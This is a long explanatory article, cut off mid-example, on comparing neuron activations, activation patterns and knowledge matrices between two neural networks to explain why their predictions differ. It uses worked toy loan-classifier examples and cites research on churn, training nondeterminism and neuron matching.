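# Comparing neuron activations between two neural networks to explain why their predictions differ

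## Two networks, one input, two predictions

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as a decision to lend. Its output depends on many numbers called weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of labelled examples. Training again on slightly different examples gives different weights, and for some inputs a different output. One way to find out why is to run the same input through both networks, record the numbers that their inner units (neurons) produce, called activations, and look for differences that account for the different outputs.

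Two networks with the same design, and the same training data except for a few changed labels, can give opposite decisions on the same loan application. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, built a method for producing such pairs deliberately. They train a network f on a dataset D, flip a few influential labels to get D′, train f′ on D′, and check whether the prediction for one chosen person changes. On the German credit dataset, they also tried every permitted single-label change for 182 people, and for 38 of them at least one change reversed the prediction. Black and Fredrikson, in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, study a closely related problem, in which a person's outcome depends on whether one other person was in the training data.

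The applicant can't tell from either result what happened inside the network. Perhaps f′ now evaluates her application in a different way, or perhaps her score was just below the cutoff and a small change raised it above.

### A classifier with three neurons

Networks arrange their neurons in layers, and any layer between the input and the output is a hidden layer. A hidden neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds the results and a constant together to get its pre-activation. A rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the neuron is "on" if its activation is above zero.

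An invented lender's network might have one hidden layer of three neurons, with income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars:

- neuron 1: income − debt
- neuron 2: debt − 0.5
- neuron 3: income − 5

An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 2 produces pre-activations of 2, 1.5 and −1, so the activations are 2, 1.5 and 0. Her activation pattern, the list of which neurons are on, is (1, 1, 0). The final layer, or classifier head, combines the activations into a raw score, the logit:

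logit = 1 × 2 − 1.5 × 1.5 + 2 × 0 = −0.25

A positive logit means "accept" and a negative one means "refuse", so this network predicts "refuse" for her. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, converts the logit into a probability of "accept", here about 44 percent. Inputs with a logit of exactly zero form the decision boundary, and a logit near zero means a close decision. With more than two classes, the head produces one logit per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest logit.

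The vector [2, 1.5, 0] is this layer's representation of the applicant. A second applicant, with an income of 6 and a debt of 3, has the representation [3, 2.5, 1]. Stacking these vectors gives a representation matrix, with one row per applicant and one column per neuron. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses this matrix as the starting point for comparing networks. Each column shows what one neuron responds to across all the applicants, and it can reveal changes that no single row contains.

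### Two ways to turn a refusal into an acceptance

Small changes to this network can reverse the decision by quite different routes. Each row below shows the same applicant.

| Network | Change from the original | Pre-activations | Pattern | Logit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 2, 1.5, −1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.25 | refuse |
| A | head weight on neuron 2 goes from −1.5 to −1.2 | 2, 1.5, −1 | (1, 1, 0) | +0.20 | accept |
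| B | neuron 3 becomes income − 3.5 | 2, 1.5, 0.5 | (1, 1, 1) | +0.75 | accept |
| C | A's change, and neuron 3 becomes income − 3.99 | 2, 1.5, 0.01 | (1, 1, 1) | +0.22 | accept |

Network A shows a margin shift, where the output changes enough to cross the decision boundary but the activation pattern stays the same. The same two neurons push the output in the same directions as before, but one pushes slightly less. Network B shows a structural change, where different neurons, features or pathways produce the prediction. Neuron 3 played no part in the refusal, but without its contribution B would still refuse her.

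Network C's pattern differs from the original's, so its flip is not a margin shift as just defined. Yet neuron 3 adds only 0.02 to the logit, and C would accept the applicant without it. Comparing patterns alone would put B and C in the same class, even though the newly active neuron explains the acceptance only in B.

### Flips, agreement and churn

A prediction flip is a case in which two networks assign different classes to the same input. Churn is the share of inputs on which that happens. For a sample S of inputs, *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives it as

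C(f, f′; S) = (1/|S|) × Σ 1[f(x) ≠ f′(x)]

where f(x) and f′(x) stand for the predicted classes, the sum runs over every input x in S, and the bracket counts 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. Agreement is 1 − C.

Accuracy is a poor guide to churn. If one classifier is 90 percent accurate and another 91, churn can be as low as 1 percent, if the better model keeps every correct answer of the other and adds some, or as high as 19 percent, if the two never err on the same input. The upper figure is the sum of the two error rates, which *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves churn cannot exceed. Real pairs can fall well inside that range and still disagree often. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, 2026) reports flips on 8.0 to 21.8 percent of test cases in nine chemistry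 benchmarks, while accuracy changed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points.

Churn also doesn't measure how far a logit moves. A change from −0.01 to +0.01 counts the same as one from −5 to +5. For this reason, Bhojanapalli and colleagues added a measure that compares the full sets of class probabilities, and a measure of confidence, defined as the gap between the most likely class and the runner-up. When a single applicant's prediction flips, the two logits are the first thing to look at.

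### What can differ between two training runs

Two networks may differ because someone added, removed or redrew training examples, or because the same examples had different labels. Training twice on identical data can also produce different networks. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), following earlier work by Pham and colleagues, divides the causes of this variation into two groups, algorithmic and implementation-level. The algorithmic causes include the random starting weights, the order of the training examples, and random alterations of the examples (data augmentation). The implementation-level causes come from the hardware and its software, and include parallel processing, automatic selection of low-level routines, and rounding.

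*Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes that the result of a sum on parallel hardware depends on the order in which the machine combines the parts. This happens because of rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1000 and then another 4 gives 1000, because each sum rounds back to 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Graphics processors can combine partial sums in a different order each time, so two supposedly identical runs can differ in the last digit.

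Training amplifies such drift. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, and the trained models varied about as much as they did under any other source of randomness. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues fixed every random choice, repeated runs on CPUs produced identical networks, but on GPUs the weights diverged within 100 training steps.

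If the loan applicant's decision changes after a label is changed, that is weak evidence that the label changed the decision, because another training run on the original labels might also have produced a network that accepts her.

### When neuron 17 is the same neuron in both networks

Suppose someone swaps the lender's neurons 2 and 3, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. Every applicant gets the same logit as before. But the applicant's pattern changes from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1), so a position-by-position comparison would show that two of the three neurons changed state, even though only the numbering changed. A layer of three neurons can be ordered in 6 ways, and a layer of 256 in more than 10 to the power 500.

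In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves every network output unchanged. The neuron's activation doubles, but whether it is on or off stays the same.

How hard it is to compare neurons between two networks depends on how the networks were created. When they are trained independently, each starts from its own random weights, so neuron 17 in one has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the other. An analyst must first pair up the neurons or use a measure that ignores their order. For example, *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) matches hidden units across runs by their incoming and outgoing weights before comparing them.

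In a fine-tuned pair, one network starts from the other's weights and is trained further, and a neuron in one usually corresponds to the neuron at the same position in the other. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) checked this by comparing the pre-trained version of the language model Llama 3.1 8B with the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. It labelled each neuron of one type with the token (a word or piece of a word) that the neuron promotes most, and 75.4 percent of neurons had the same label in both versions. That is far more than would match if the numbering were arbitrary. The remaining quarter may not have changed function, because a single token is a crude description of a neuron. For a fine-tuned pair, it therefore makes sense to subtract one network's activations from the other's, neuron by neuron. *Model Merging* (2026) makes the same distinction for combining two networks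 into one. Separately trained networks need their neurons reordered, while for models with a shared pre-trained ancestor the main difficulty is interference between the tasks they have learned.

The loan example falls between the two. If f and f′ start from the same random weights and differ only in a few labels, their neurons begin in matching positions. It is tempting to assume that they stay there, and Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, give good reason not to. They trained two copies of an image classifier from the same starting weights, with the same data order and deterministic arithmetic, after disturbing one copy slightly. Altering a single weight at the start sent the copies to different solutions. The evidence is a "barrier": when the researchers blended the two finished sets of weights, the blends performed much worse than either network. Reordering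 the neurons to match as closely as possible did not lower the barrier, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions and had not merely shuffled their neurons. (Kwok and colleagues allow that a better matching method might do more, though they think it unlikely.)

The same disturbance did far less harm when it came only 0.5 percent of the way through training. A flipped label can affect a retrained network from the first pass through the data, which is the sensitive period, so an analyst has to check that the two networks' neurons still correspond. Fine-tuning is generally steadier, but Kwok and colleagues found exceptions. For the language model BERT on two of their tasks, the checkpoint with the longest pre-training gave the largest barriers.

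### Similar inside, similar in output

Klabunde and colleagues distinguish representational similarity, which compares hidden-layer activations for the same inputs, from functional similarity, which compares outputs and has agreement as its simplest form. Neither guarantees the other. Networks can produce the same outputs from different representations, and network A in the table has exactly the same hidden representation as the original but gives the opposite answer because only the head differs. According to Klabunde and colleagues, if two networks differ substantially in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the head accounts for the whole difference.

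*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) examines how much a network's hidden representation can vary without changing its output. It studies two-layer networks without ReLU, where the hidden representation is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation to Qh but leaves the output the same, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. The paper uses this kind of freedom to construct a network that solves its task perfectly and whose hidden representations, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant. Adding a ReLU rules out most choices of Q, though reordering and positive rescaling of the hidden neurons remain, and simulations with nonlinear networks showed the same separation of function from representation. But among networks that solve the task with the smallest possible weights, the training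 data alone determines the similarities between hidden representations, and networks that tolerate noise in their weights are also confined to representations that reflect the task.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses "functional similarity" in a different sense. It calls two representations functionally similar if each contains all the information about the correct answer that the other contains, so that ideal heads would predict equally well from either. Under that definition, representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but not the reverse. This is consistent with Klabunde and colleagues, because real networks use trained heads, which can differ. From here on, "functional similarity" refers to the similarity of actual outputs.

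Two models can also make the same predictions for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that agreed on every data point (zero churn), although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history.

### Three levels of structural change

An analyst can test for structural change at three levels. The most direct test is to check which neurons are on. The next level up is features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, often as a combination of activations across many neurons. "High debt relative to income" could be one. The last level is pathways, the chains of connections through which neurons or features cause the output. Testing a pathway requires an intervention, such as removing neuron 3's contribution and recomputing the logit, because a neuron can be on without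 affecting the decision, as in network C.

The same two networks can match at some levels and differ at others. Suppose retraining changes the lender's neuron 2 from "debt − 0.5" to "income − 2.5". For the applicant with an income of 4, the neuron's activation is still 1.5, so her pattern, representation and logit stay the same. But the neuron that counts against her now measures income instead of debt. Her row of the representation matrix doesn't show this change, but the second applicant's row does, because the neuron's activation there rises from 2.5 to 3.5.

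Large networks show similar mismatches. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examined networks that had learned several cognitive tasks and had no clusters of specialised units. Combinations of units still separated the tasks cleanly. In language models, combinations of units also separated the processing of grammar from that of meaning, even though the same units took part in both, so examining neurons one at a time would have missed the division.

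In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on mathematical problems they had initially solved poorly. For each task, they traced the circuit, the part of the network that accounts for most of its performance on that task. On three tasks, the circuit's connections changed at two to three times the rate of its components. These components are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which are much coarser than neurons, so the result does not show that individual neurons stayed the same. It does show that a list of the components involved can look stable while the connections between them change.

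## On/off patterns and the linear function a network applies to an input

A ReLU network is nonlinear only because its neurons switch on and off. Any single input fixes which neurons are on, and the rest of the calculation is multiplication and addition. The network therefore applies a linear function to that input (strictly an affine one, because it includes a constant), and an analyst can write down its coefficients. When two networks give different predictions for the same input, the analyst can compare their on/off patterns and their coefficients.

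### Multiplying the masked weights

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write the activation pattern as one list of zeros and ones per hidden layer. They turn each list into a mask, a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Multiplying a layer's pre-activations by its mask gives the same result as applying ReLU to them. With L hidden layers, substituting one layer into the next gives

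output = W_out D_L W_L … D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 x + b*

where W_1 to W_L are the weights of the hidden layers, W_out is the classifier head, and b* collects all the biases after they have passed through the later masks and weights. Once the masks are fixed, the whole product is a single matrix.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example of a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The first layer has pre-activations x1, x2 and −x2, and activations h1, h2 and h3. The second layer has pre-activations −h1 + h2 − h3, h2 and h3. The output is the second layer's first activation minus its second plus its third. The input (1, 2) turns on only the first two neurons in each layer, so the output is (−x1 + x2) − x2 = −x1, which is −1 for this input. Every input with 0 < x1 < x2 produces the same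 pattern, so the network outputs −x1 for all of them.

Inputs with the same on/off pattern in one network always share a linear function. *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to group inputs that a network processes alike. In two networks, the same pattern can produce different coefficients because the networks' weights differ.

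### Hamming similarity

The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions where they differ, and *The Space Between* (2025) defines it over all the hidden neurons of a network. With N hidden neurons, the Hamming similarity is

1 − (number of neurons whose state differs) / N

Activation similarity is usually used to compare two inputs in one network, and Kim and colleagues use it to pick training labels. To explain a prediction flip, the analyst holds the input fixed and changes the network. Counting the neurons that share an on/off state makes sense only if the neurons are in the same order in both networks, since reordering alone can lower the similarity.

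Chaudhari and Moura (2026), in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, compare a network in this way with its own state at the start of training. They study one hidden layer of m neurons and train only the biases. For each training input, they count the neurons that have switched on or off since the start. They prove that over a fixed training period this number very probably grows no faster than the square root of m, so the share of switched neurons shrinks as the network widens. The bound on that share is eight times smaller at 16,384 neurons than at 256, the largest and smallest widths in their experiments. If real shares followed the bound, a similarity of 0.98 in the widest network would correspond to 0.84 in the narrowest. Networks may behave differently when all the weights are trained, but the result is a reason not to compare Hamming similarities across networks of different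 widths.

Light retraining should also leave the patterns highly similar. According to *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026), a small enough change to the weights leaves the pattern intact for almost every input, and in its experiments patterns tended to settle earlier in training than the weights did. A network and its fine-tuned version can therefore have nearly identical patterns on an input even when their predictions for it differ.

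Exact matches are a much stricter requirement. Craighero and colleagues grouped images of handwritten digits by shared patterns, working backwards from the last layer until every image in a group had the same predicted label. In networks with at most 160 hidden neurons, the groups averaged only three to five images, and most misclassified images were in a group of their own. These comparisons are within one network, but they suggest how finely patterns divide the inputs. In a network with many thousands of neurons, at least one is likely to change state after retraining, so a margin shift in the strict sense, with no neuron switching, will probably be rare. It is therefore more useful in practice to measure how much the switched neurons contributed.

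The layer in which on/off states differ may matter too. In *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024) replaced all the activations in one layer of a trained image classifier with their on/off states, multiplied by a constant to keep the scale right, and measured accuracy without retraining. For a digit classifier, they estimate that the states of the first and last layers contain over 90 percent of the information needed. Accuracy fell more when they replaced a middle layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, replacing the last convolutional layer's activations also left accuracy close to the original. These results are a reason to report Hamming similarity for each layer, but they don't show the effect of switching a single neuron, because the experiment replaced whole layers.

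### Separating weight changes from switching

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how the parts of a changed output can be separated. It has pre-activations

z1 = x1 − 0.5x2 and z2 = −x1 + x2

and output h1 − 4h2 − 1, where h1 and h2 are the activations. A positive output means one class and a negative output the other. Two retrained versions play the same roles as the lender's networks A and B, so they keep those letters. In network A, z1 becomes 0.8x1 − 0.7x2. In network B, z2 becomes −0.4x1 + x2. For the input (2, 1):

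| Network | z1, z2 | Pattern | Hamming similarity to original | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5, −1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.9, −1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.1 |
| B | 1.5, 0.2 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Both predictions flip. Network A is a margin shift, while in network B the second neuron turns on.

Let F(W, S) be the output of a network with weights W (including biases) when the analyst sets the on/off states to S by hand. Stargalla and colleagues define this function for any list of states, including lists that no input can produce. If the original network has weights W and states S, and the retrained one has W′ and S′, then the two outputs are y = F(W, S) and y′ = F(W′, S′). Adding and subtracting F(W′, S) gives

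y′ − y = [F(W′, S) − F(W, S)] + [F(W′, S′) − F(W′, S)]

The first bracket is the weight part, which is the effect of switching to the new weights while keeping the old on/off states. The second is the switching part, which is the effect of then changing to the new states.

In network A, no neuron changes state, so the switching part is zero and the weight part is −0.6. In network B, keeping the second neuron off under the new weights gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, the same as the original output, so the weight part is zero and the switching part is −0.8.

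The split also distinguishes two of the lender's networks, B and C, which have the same Hamming similarity to the original. In B, switching accounts for the entire change of +1. In C, where the third neuron was barely on, the weight part is +0.45 and the switching part is only +0.02.

Unfortunately, the answer depends on the order of subtraction. An analyst could equally well change the states first and the weights second:

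y′ − y = [F(W, S′) − F(W, S)] + [F(W′, S′) − F(W, S′)]

For network B, F(W, S′) is 1.5 − 4 × (−1) − 1 = 4.5. The switching part is now +4 and the weight part is −4.8. They still add up to −0.8, but the switching part has changed sign.

The +4 comes from a value that never occurs when either network processes this input. The second neuron has a pre-activation of −1 in the original network, and forcing it on sends that −1 to the output, where a weight of −4 turns it into +4. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) also treats the pattern as a variable separate from the input, and notes that a change of pattern chosen this way may not be feasible for the network. Some patterns are impossible for every input. Sudjianto and colleagues give a six-neuron network in which (1, 0; 0, 0, 1, 1) can never occur, because when only the first neuron of the first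 layer is on, any input strong enough to turn on the last two neurons of the second layer also turns on the other two.

Averaging the two orders doesn't help much. In network B, the second neuron's activation is 0.2 and it lowers the output by 0.8, but averaging gives a switching part of +1.6, which would mean that turning the neuron on favoured the original class.

Changing the weights gradually gives another account. Suppose the coefficient of x1 in z2 moves from −1 to −0.4. The output stays the same until the coefficient reaches −0.5, where the neuron's pre-activation is zero. The neuron then turns on without a jump in the output, and the whole change of −0.8 occurs as the coefficient moves from −0.5 to −0.4. On this account, switching contributes nothing directly, but it lets later weight changes affect the output.

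The weight-first order uses activations that really occurred for neurons that turn on, and the states-first order does so for neurons that turn off. Most pairs of networks will have both kinds of neuron, so neither order avoids impossible values altogether. A simpler option in the last hidden layer is to multiply each neuron's activation by its outgoing weight in both networks and take the difference. In network B this gives 0 for the first neuron and −0.8 for the second, with no forced states. Each difference still includes the effects of changes in earlier layers, so the method shows which neurons in the last hidden layer passed the change to the output, but not where the change began.

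### Different patterns, similar functions

Hamming similarity gives a neuron that barely crosses zero the same weight as one that becomes strongly active. Suppose a network C has z2 = −0.49x1 + x2. For the input (2, 1), its second neuron has an activation of 0.02, and the output is 0.42. The pattern is (1, 1), as in network B, but the prediction doesn't flip because, with the other weights unchanged, that requires the second neuron's activation to exceed 0.125.

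The tiny activation has a large effect on the linear function. The original network applies x1 − 0.5x2 − 1 to this input, and network C applies 2.96x1 − 4.5x2 − 1. The output hardly changes because a neuron's contribution starts at zero when it switches on, but the coefficient of x1 nearly triples. The two networks can therefore give quite different outputs for nearby inputs.

A changed pattern does not always change the linear function. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) distinguishes an activation region, the set of inputs with one pattern, from a linear region, a connected set of inputs on which the network's slope is constant. One linear region can contain several activation regions. This happens when an entire layer is off, because earlier neurons can then switch without affecting the output, or when two neighbouring patterns produce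 the same coefficients by coincidence.

Stargalla and colleagues use a six-neuron network that has seven activation patterns but only three linear pieces, with outputs 0, −x1 and −x2. Four of the six neurons change state between the inputs (2, −1) and (2, 1), a Hamming similarity of one third, but the network outputs −x2 for both. Stargalla and colleagues also found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in the literature, which give counts between three and seven for this network.

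Such coincidences should be uncommon in trained networks. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for typical weights, most activation regions have different slopes. But the analyst can't tell from the pattern how much the two linear functions differ, and has to compute their coefficients.

### Gates that are never fully on or off

Many language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Swish, for example, multiplies the pre-activation z by sigmoid(z), a number between 0 and 1 that acts as a gate. At z = −1 the gate is about 0.27, so the neuron outputs about −0.27, where a ReLU neuron would output 0. At z = 0.2 the gate is about 0.55. If network B used Swish, its second neuron's gate would rise from about 0.27 to 0.55 instead of switching from off to on.

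For activation functions in general, the ratio of a neuron's activation to its pre-activation, f(z)/z, replaces its on/off state. For ReLU this ratio is 1 or 0. *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes how the gate of a smooth function moves continuously as the weights change, whereas a ReLU gate switches. The identity above still holds if S is a list of ratios. But almost any retraining will change every ratio at least slightly, so an analyst has to choose a tolerance for calling a pattern "unchanged".

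*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applies this approach to language models including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Golden fixed three nonlinear parts of the models at their values for one text: the gates, the scaling factors in normalization, and the attention weights on earlier tokens. The resulting linear map reproduced the model's final internal vector with an error of roughly one part in a million at 32-bit precision. Even a slightly different input requires a new map, whereas a ReLU network keeps the same linear function until some neuron switches.

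### The knowledge matrix

Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, studies a way of comparing these linear functions directly. Earlier work by Leblanc and colleagues introduced the object, called the knowledge matrix, which has one row for each class, one column for each input coordinate and a final column for the biases. To build it, the analyst multiplies the masked weights together as above, then multiplies each coefficient by the value of its input coordinate. If J is the matrix of coefficients and c the vector of accumulated biases, then

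M(x) = [J diag(x) | c]

where diag(x) is a diagonal matrix with the input's coordinates along its diagonal. Each row adds up to the logit of its class, because J x + c is the network's output. For a smooth activation function, the ratios f(z)/z take the place of the masks and the row sums remain exact.

The two-neuron networks have a single output, so each matrix has one row. For the input (2, 1):

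| Network | x1 column | x2 column | Bias column | Sum (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| A | 1.6 | −0.7 | −1 | −0.1 |
| B | 5.2 | −4.5 | −1 | −0.3 |
| C | 5.92 | −4.5 | −1 | 0.42 |

Networks A and B make the same prediction, but the matrix shows two large opposing contributions in B that are absent from A.

The comparison doesn't require pairing neurons. Each entry of the knowledge matrix is a sum over all routes from an input coordinate to an output, so reordering the hidden neurons doesn't change it. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change it either, because the factors cancel along each route. Armenta proves a stronger result for ReLU networks: if two networks compute the same function in a neighbourhood of x, they have the same knowledge matrix at x, even if their architectures differ. The only exceptions are inputs exactly on a boundary between regions. The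 converse holds when no coordinate of x is zero, because a zero coordinate makes its column zero whatever the coefficients were.

Two networks can have the same hidden activations on an input but different matrices. This happened when the lender's neuron changed from "debt − 0.5" to "income − 2.5" while the applicant's activations and logit stayed the same. Her matrix entries were 4 for income, −5 for debt and 0.75 for the biases before retraining, and −2, −2 and 3.75 after it. Both rows add up to −0.25, but her income now counts against her. The matrix shows this change from her input alone, while finding it from activations required a second applicant. Armenta proves that, under mild conditions, arbitrarily small weight changes can leave all the hidden activations and the output at x unchanged while altering the function around x.

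The matrix adds up all the routes through the network, so it can miss a structural change in the pathways that leaves the local function the same. In one of Armenta's examples, two hidden neurons contribute x and 2x to the output in one network and 1.5x each in the other. Both networks output 3x, so their knowledge matrices are identical. For ReLU networks, the matrix also contains the same information as a known attribution method, gradient × input (each slope times its input value), with a column added for the biases. Armenta acknowledges this and claims only that the arrangement is new and useful.

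### Changes that do and do not reach the logits

Because the rows add up to the logits, any difference between two knowledge matrices splits neatly in two. Let ΔM be the difference and Δy the resulting change in the logits. The visible part spreads each logit's change evenly across the d + 1 columns of its row. The invisible part, Q, is whatever remains, and each of its rows adds up to zero. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up:

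‖ΔM‖² = ‖Δy‖² / (d + 1) + ‖Q‖²

For network A, ΔM is [−0.4, −0.2, 0]. Its squared size is 0.20, of which 0.12 (60 percent) is visible. For network B, ΔM is [3.2, −4, 0]. Its squared size is 26.24, of which less than 1 percent is visible. B's new neuron makes the output far more sensitive to both inputs, but the two effects almost cancel at (2, 1).

The size of ΔM is a poor guide to whether a prediction flipped. The squared size of ΔM is 31.37 for network C, larger than for B, yet C still predicts the original class. The visible part tracks the change in the logits exactly, but subtracting the logits gives the same information. The matrix adds information about how the network would respond to nearby inputs.

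Armenta applied the split to adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer, so the input changes while the network stays the same. Armenta measured the squared ratio of the logit change to the matrix change, which equals 1 when a single pixel changes without any neuron switching. Across six attack methods and three image classifiers, the median was at most 0.23. Armenta also proved that the switches change the matrix but add nothing to the difference in logits, assuming they happen one at a time along a straight line between the two images. Moving the input along this line corresponds to gradually changing the weights in network B.

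The attacks ranked similarly across networks, but the ranking mainly reflected how far each attack pushed an image past the decision boundary. Armenta does not claim that the ratio predicts anything about an attack's outcome.

### Trying it on large image classifiers

In one experiment, Armenta tested whether standard similarity scores can show that two networks compute the same function. Armenta multiplied the activations of individual neurons by random factors between 0 and 2 and adjusted the later weights to keep the outputs the same. Armenta did this 50 times for each of three networks that sort photographs from the large ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes (ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet), and compared the last hidden representations of the original and rescaled versions on 25,000 images.

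None of the tested scores for hidden representations equalled its value for identical representations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used score that is 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.90 to 0.94. Procrustes distance, which is measured after rotating one set of activations to fit the other, was 23 to 30 percent of its maximum. A narrower range of random factors would have brought these scores closer to a perfect match. CKA was also much higher for the rescaled copies than for different architectures, which scored 0.36 to 0.54. The rescaling would not have affected CCA or PWCCA, two scores outside the test, because they are unchanged by any invertible linear transformation. It would not have affected Hamming similarity either, because no neuron switches on or off. The knowledge matrix stays the same by construction.

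Another experiment compared the three classifiers with each other. One has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer and the other two have 1,024, with no natural correspondence between the neurons of different networks. But their knowledge matrices all have 1,000 rows and 150,529 columns, so Armenta could subtract one from another for each of the 25,000 images. The table gives the root-mean-square difference per entry, alongside CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares how two networks rank the distances between images.

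| Pair | Knowledge-matrix distance | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 | 0.0169 | 0.442 | 0.419 |
| ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet | 0.0107 | 0.358 | 0.334 |
| DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet | 0.0180 | 0.539 | 0.524 |

Knowledge matrices rank the pairs in exactly the opposite order to CKA and RSA. ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet are the closest pair by knowledge matrix and the least similar by CKA and RSA. This doesn't show which measure is right, because there is no independent ranking to check against. DenseNet-121's hidden activations are also on a larger scale than the other networks'. If the same is true of its knowledge matrices, that could explain why both pairs containing it are far apart by that measure. Armenta claims only that knowledge matrices can be compared without aligning neurons, and that the comparison gives a distance for each image, while CKA and RSA give one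 score for a whole set of images.

Explaining a prediction flip requires a distance for a single input. But with this many columns, the visible part of the distance is the difference in logits divided by about 388, so two classifiers can agree on an image and still be far apart by this measure. The experiments also used only existing, fully trained networks. Armenta leaves the variation between repeated training runs to later work, so there is no baseline for judging whether the distance between an original network and a retrained one is unusually large.

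The paper reports two negative results. Leblanc and colleagues had proposed detecting adversarial images with knowledge matrices, which describe the network's local function exactly. In a test on AlexNet, an older image classifier, with 16 attack methods, activations from the last hidden layer worked better than the matrices with five of six detectors. The sixth detector did little better than chance with either. With the best detector for each attack, activations scored higher for all 16 attacks, averaging 0.918 against 0.798 for the matrices (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

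The other failure is that the linear function can stop applying when the input changes. Armenta used it to calculate the smallest change to an image that should make the classifier choose a specified different class. In all 54 attempts, the calculated change switched neurons on or off or altered which values the pooling layers selected, so the classifier applied a different linear function to the altered image. None of the 54 predictions flipped as calculated.

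## Pairing the neurons of two networks

Before comparing two independently trained networks neuron by neuron, an analyst has to find each neuron's counterpart, and some neurons have none.

### Reordering and rescaling

Exchanging the hidden neurons of the original two-neuron network, together with all their weights, gives

z1 = −x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − 0.5x2, output = −4h1 + h2 − 1

The pattern for (2, 1) changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the Hamming similarity is 0. The retrained networks A and B had higher similarities (1 and 0.5), even though their predictions flipped. Here the output is still 0.5, and the two versions agree on every input.

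Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write such an exchange with a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. If layer ℓ has weights W_ℓ and biases b_ℓ, the reordered network has

W′_ℓ = P W_ℓ, b′_ℓ = P b_ℓ, W′_(ℓ+1) = W_(ℓ+1) Pᵀ

The permutation matrix P reorders the layer's neurons, and Pᵀ reorders their outgoing weights to match. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so applying P before or after ReLU gives the same result, and Pᵀ then cancels P.

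Rescaling has the same form, with a diagonal matrix of positive numbers in place of P and its inverse in place of Pᵀ. It leaves the network's output unchanged because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c. However, it changes the sizes of the activations, which affects some of the matching methods below.

### Matching neurons by correlation

The most direct way to find a neuron's counterpart is to run the same inputs through both networks and look for a neuron that responds to them in the same way. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, did this with four image classifiers of the same design, trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. The four were almost equally accurate, at 58.65 to 58.84 percent. For neuron i in one network and neuron j in the same layer of another, the researchers computed the correlation

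c_ij = E[(X_i − μ_i)(Y_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

where X_i and Y_j are the two neurons' activations, μ and σ are their means and standard deviations, and E is the average over the validation images. (In convolutional layers, they treated each channel as one neuron and also averaged over positions in the image.)

The analyst then has to pair each neuron in one network with a different neuron in the other so that the sum of the pairs' correlations is as large as possible. This is an assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve efficiently without trying every possible set of pairs.

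Suppose an analyst receives network B with its neurons exchanged, so that their pre-activations are −0.4x1 + x2 and x1 − 0.5x2. For the inputs (2, 1), (1, 2), (3, 1) and (1, 3), the original network's neurons have activations 1.5, 0, 2.5, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 2. Those of the exchanged network B have 0.2, 1.6, 0, 2.6 and 1.5, 0, 2.5, 0. The correlations are:

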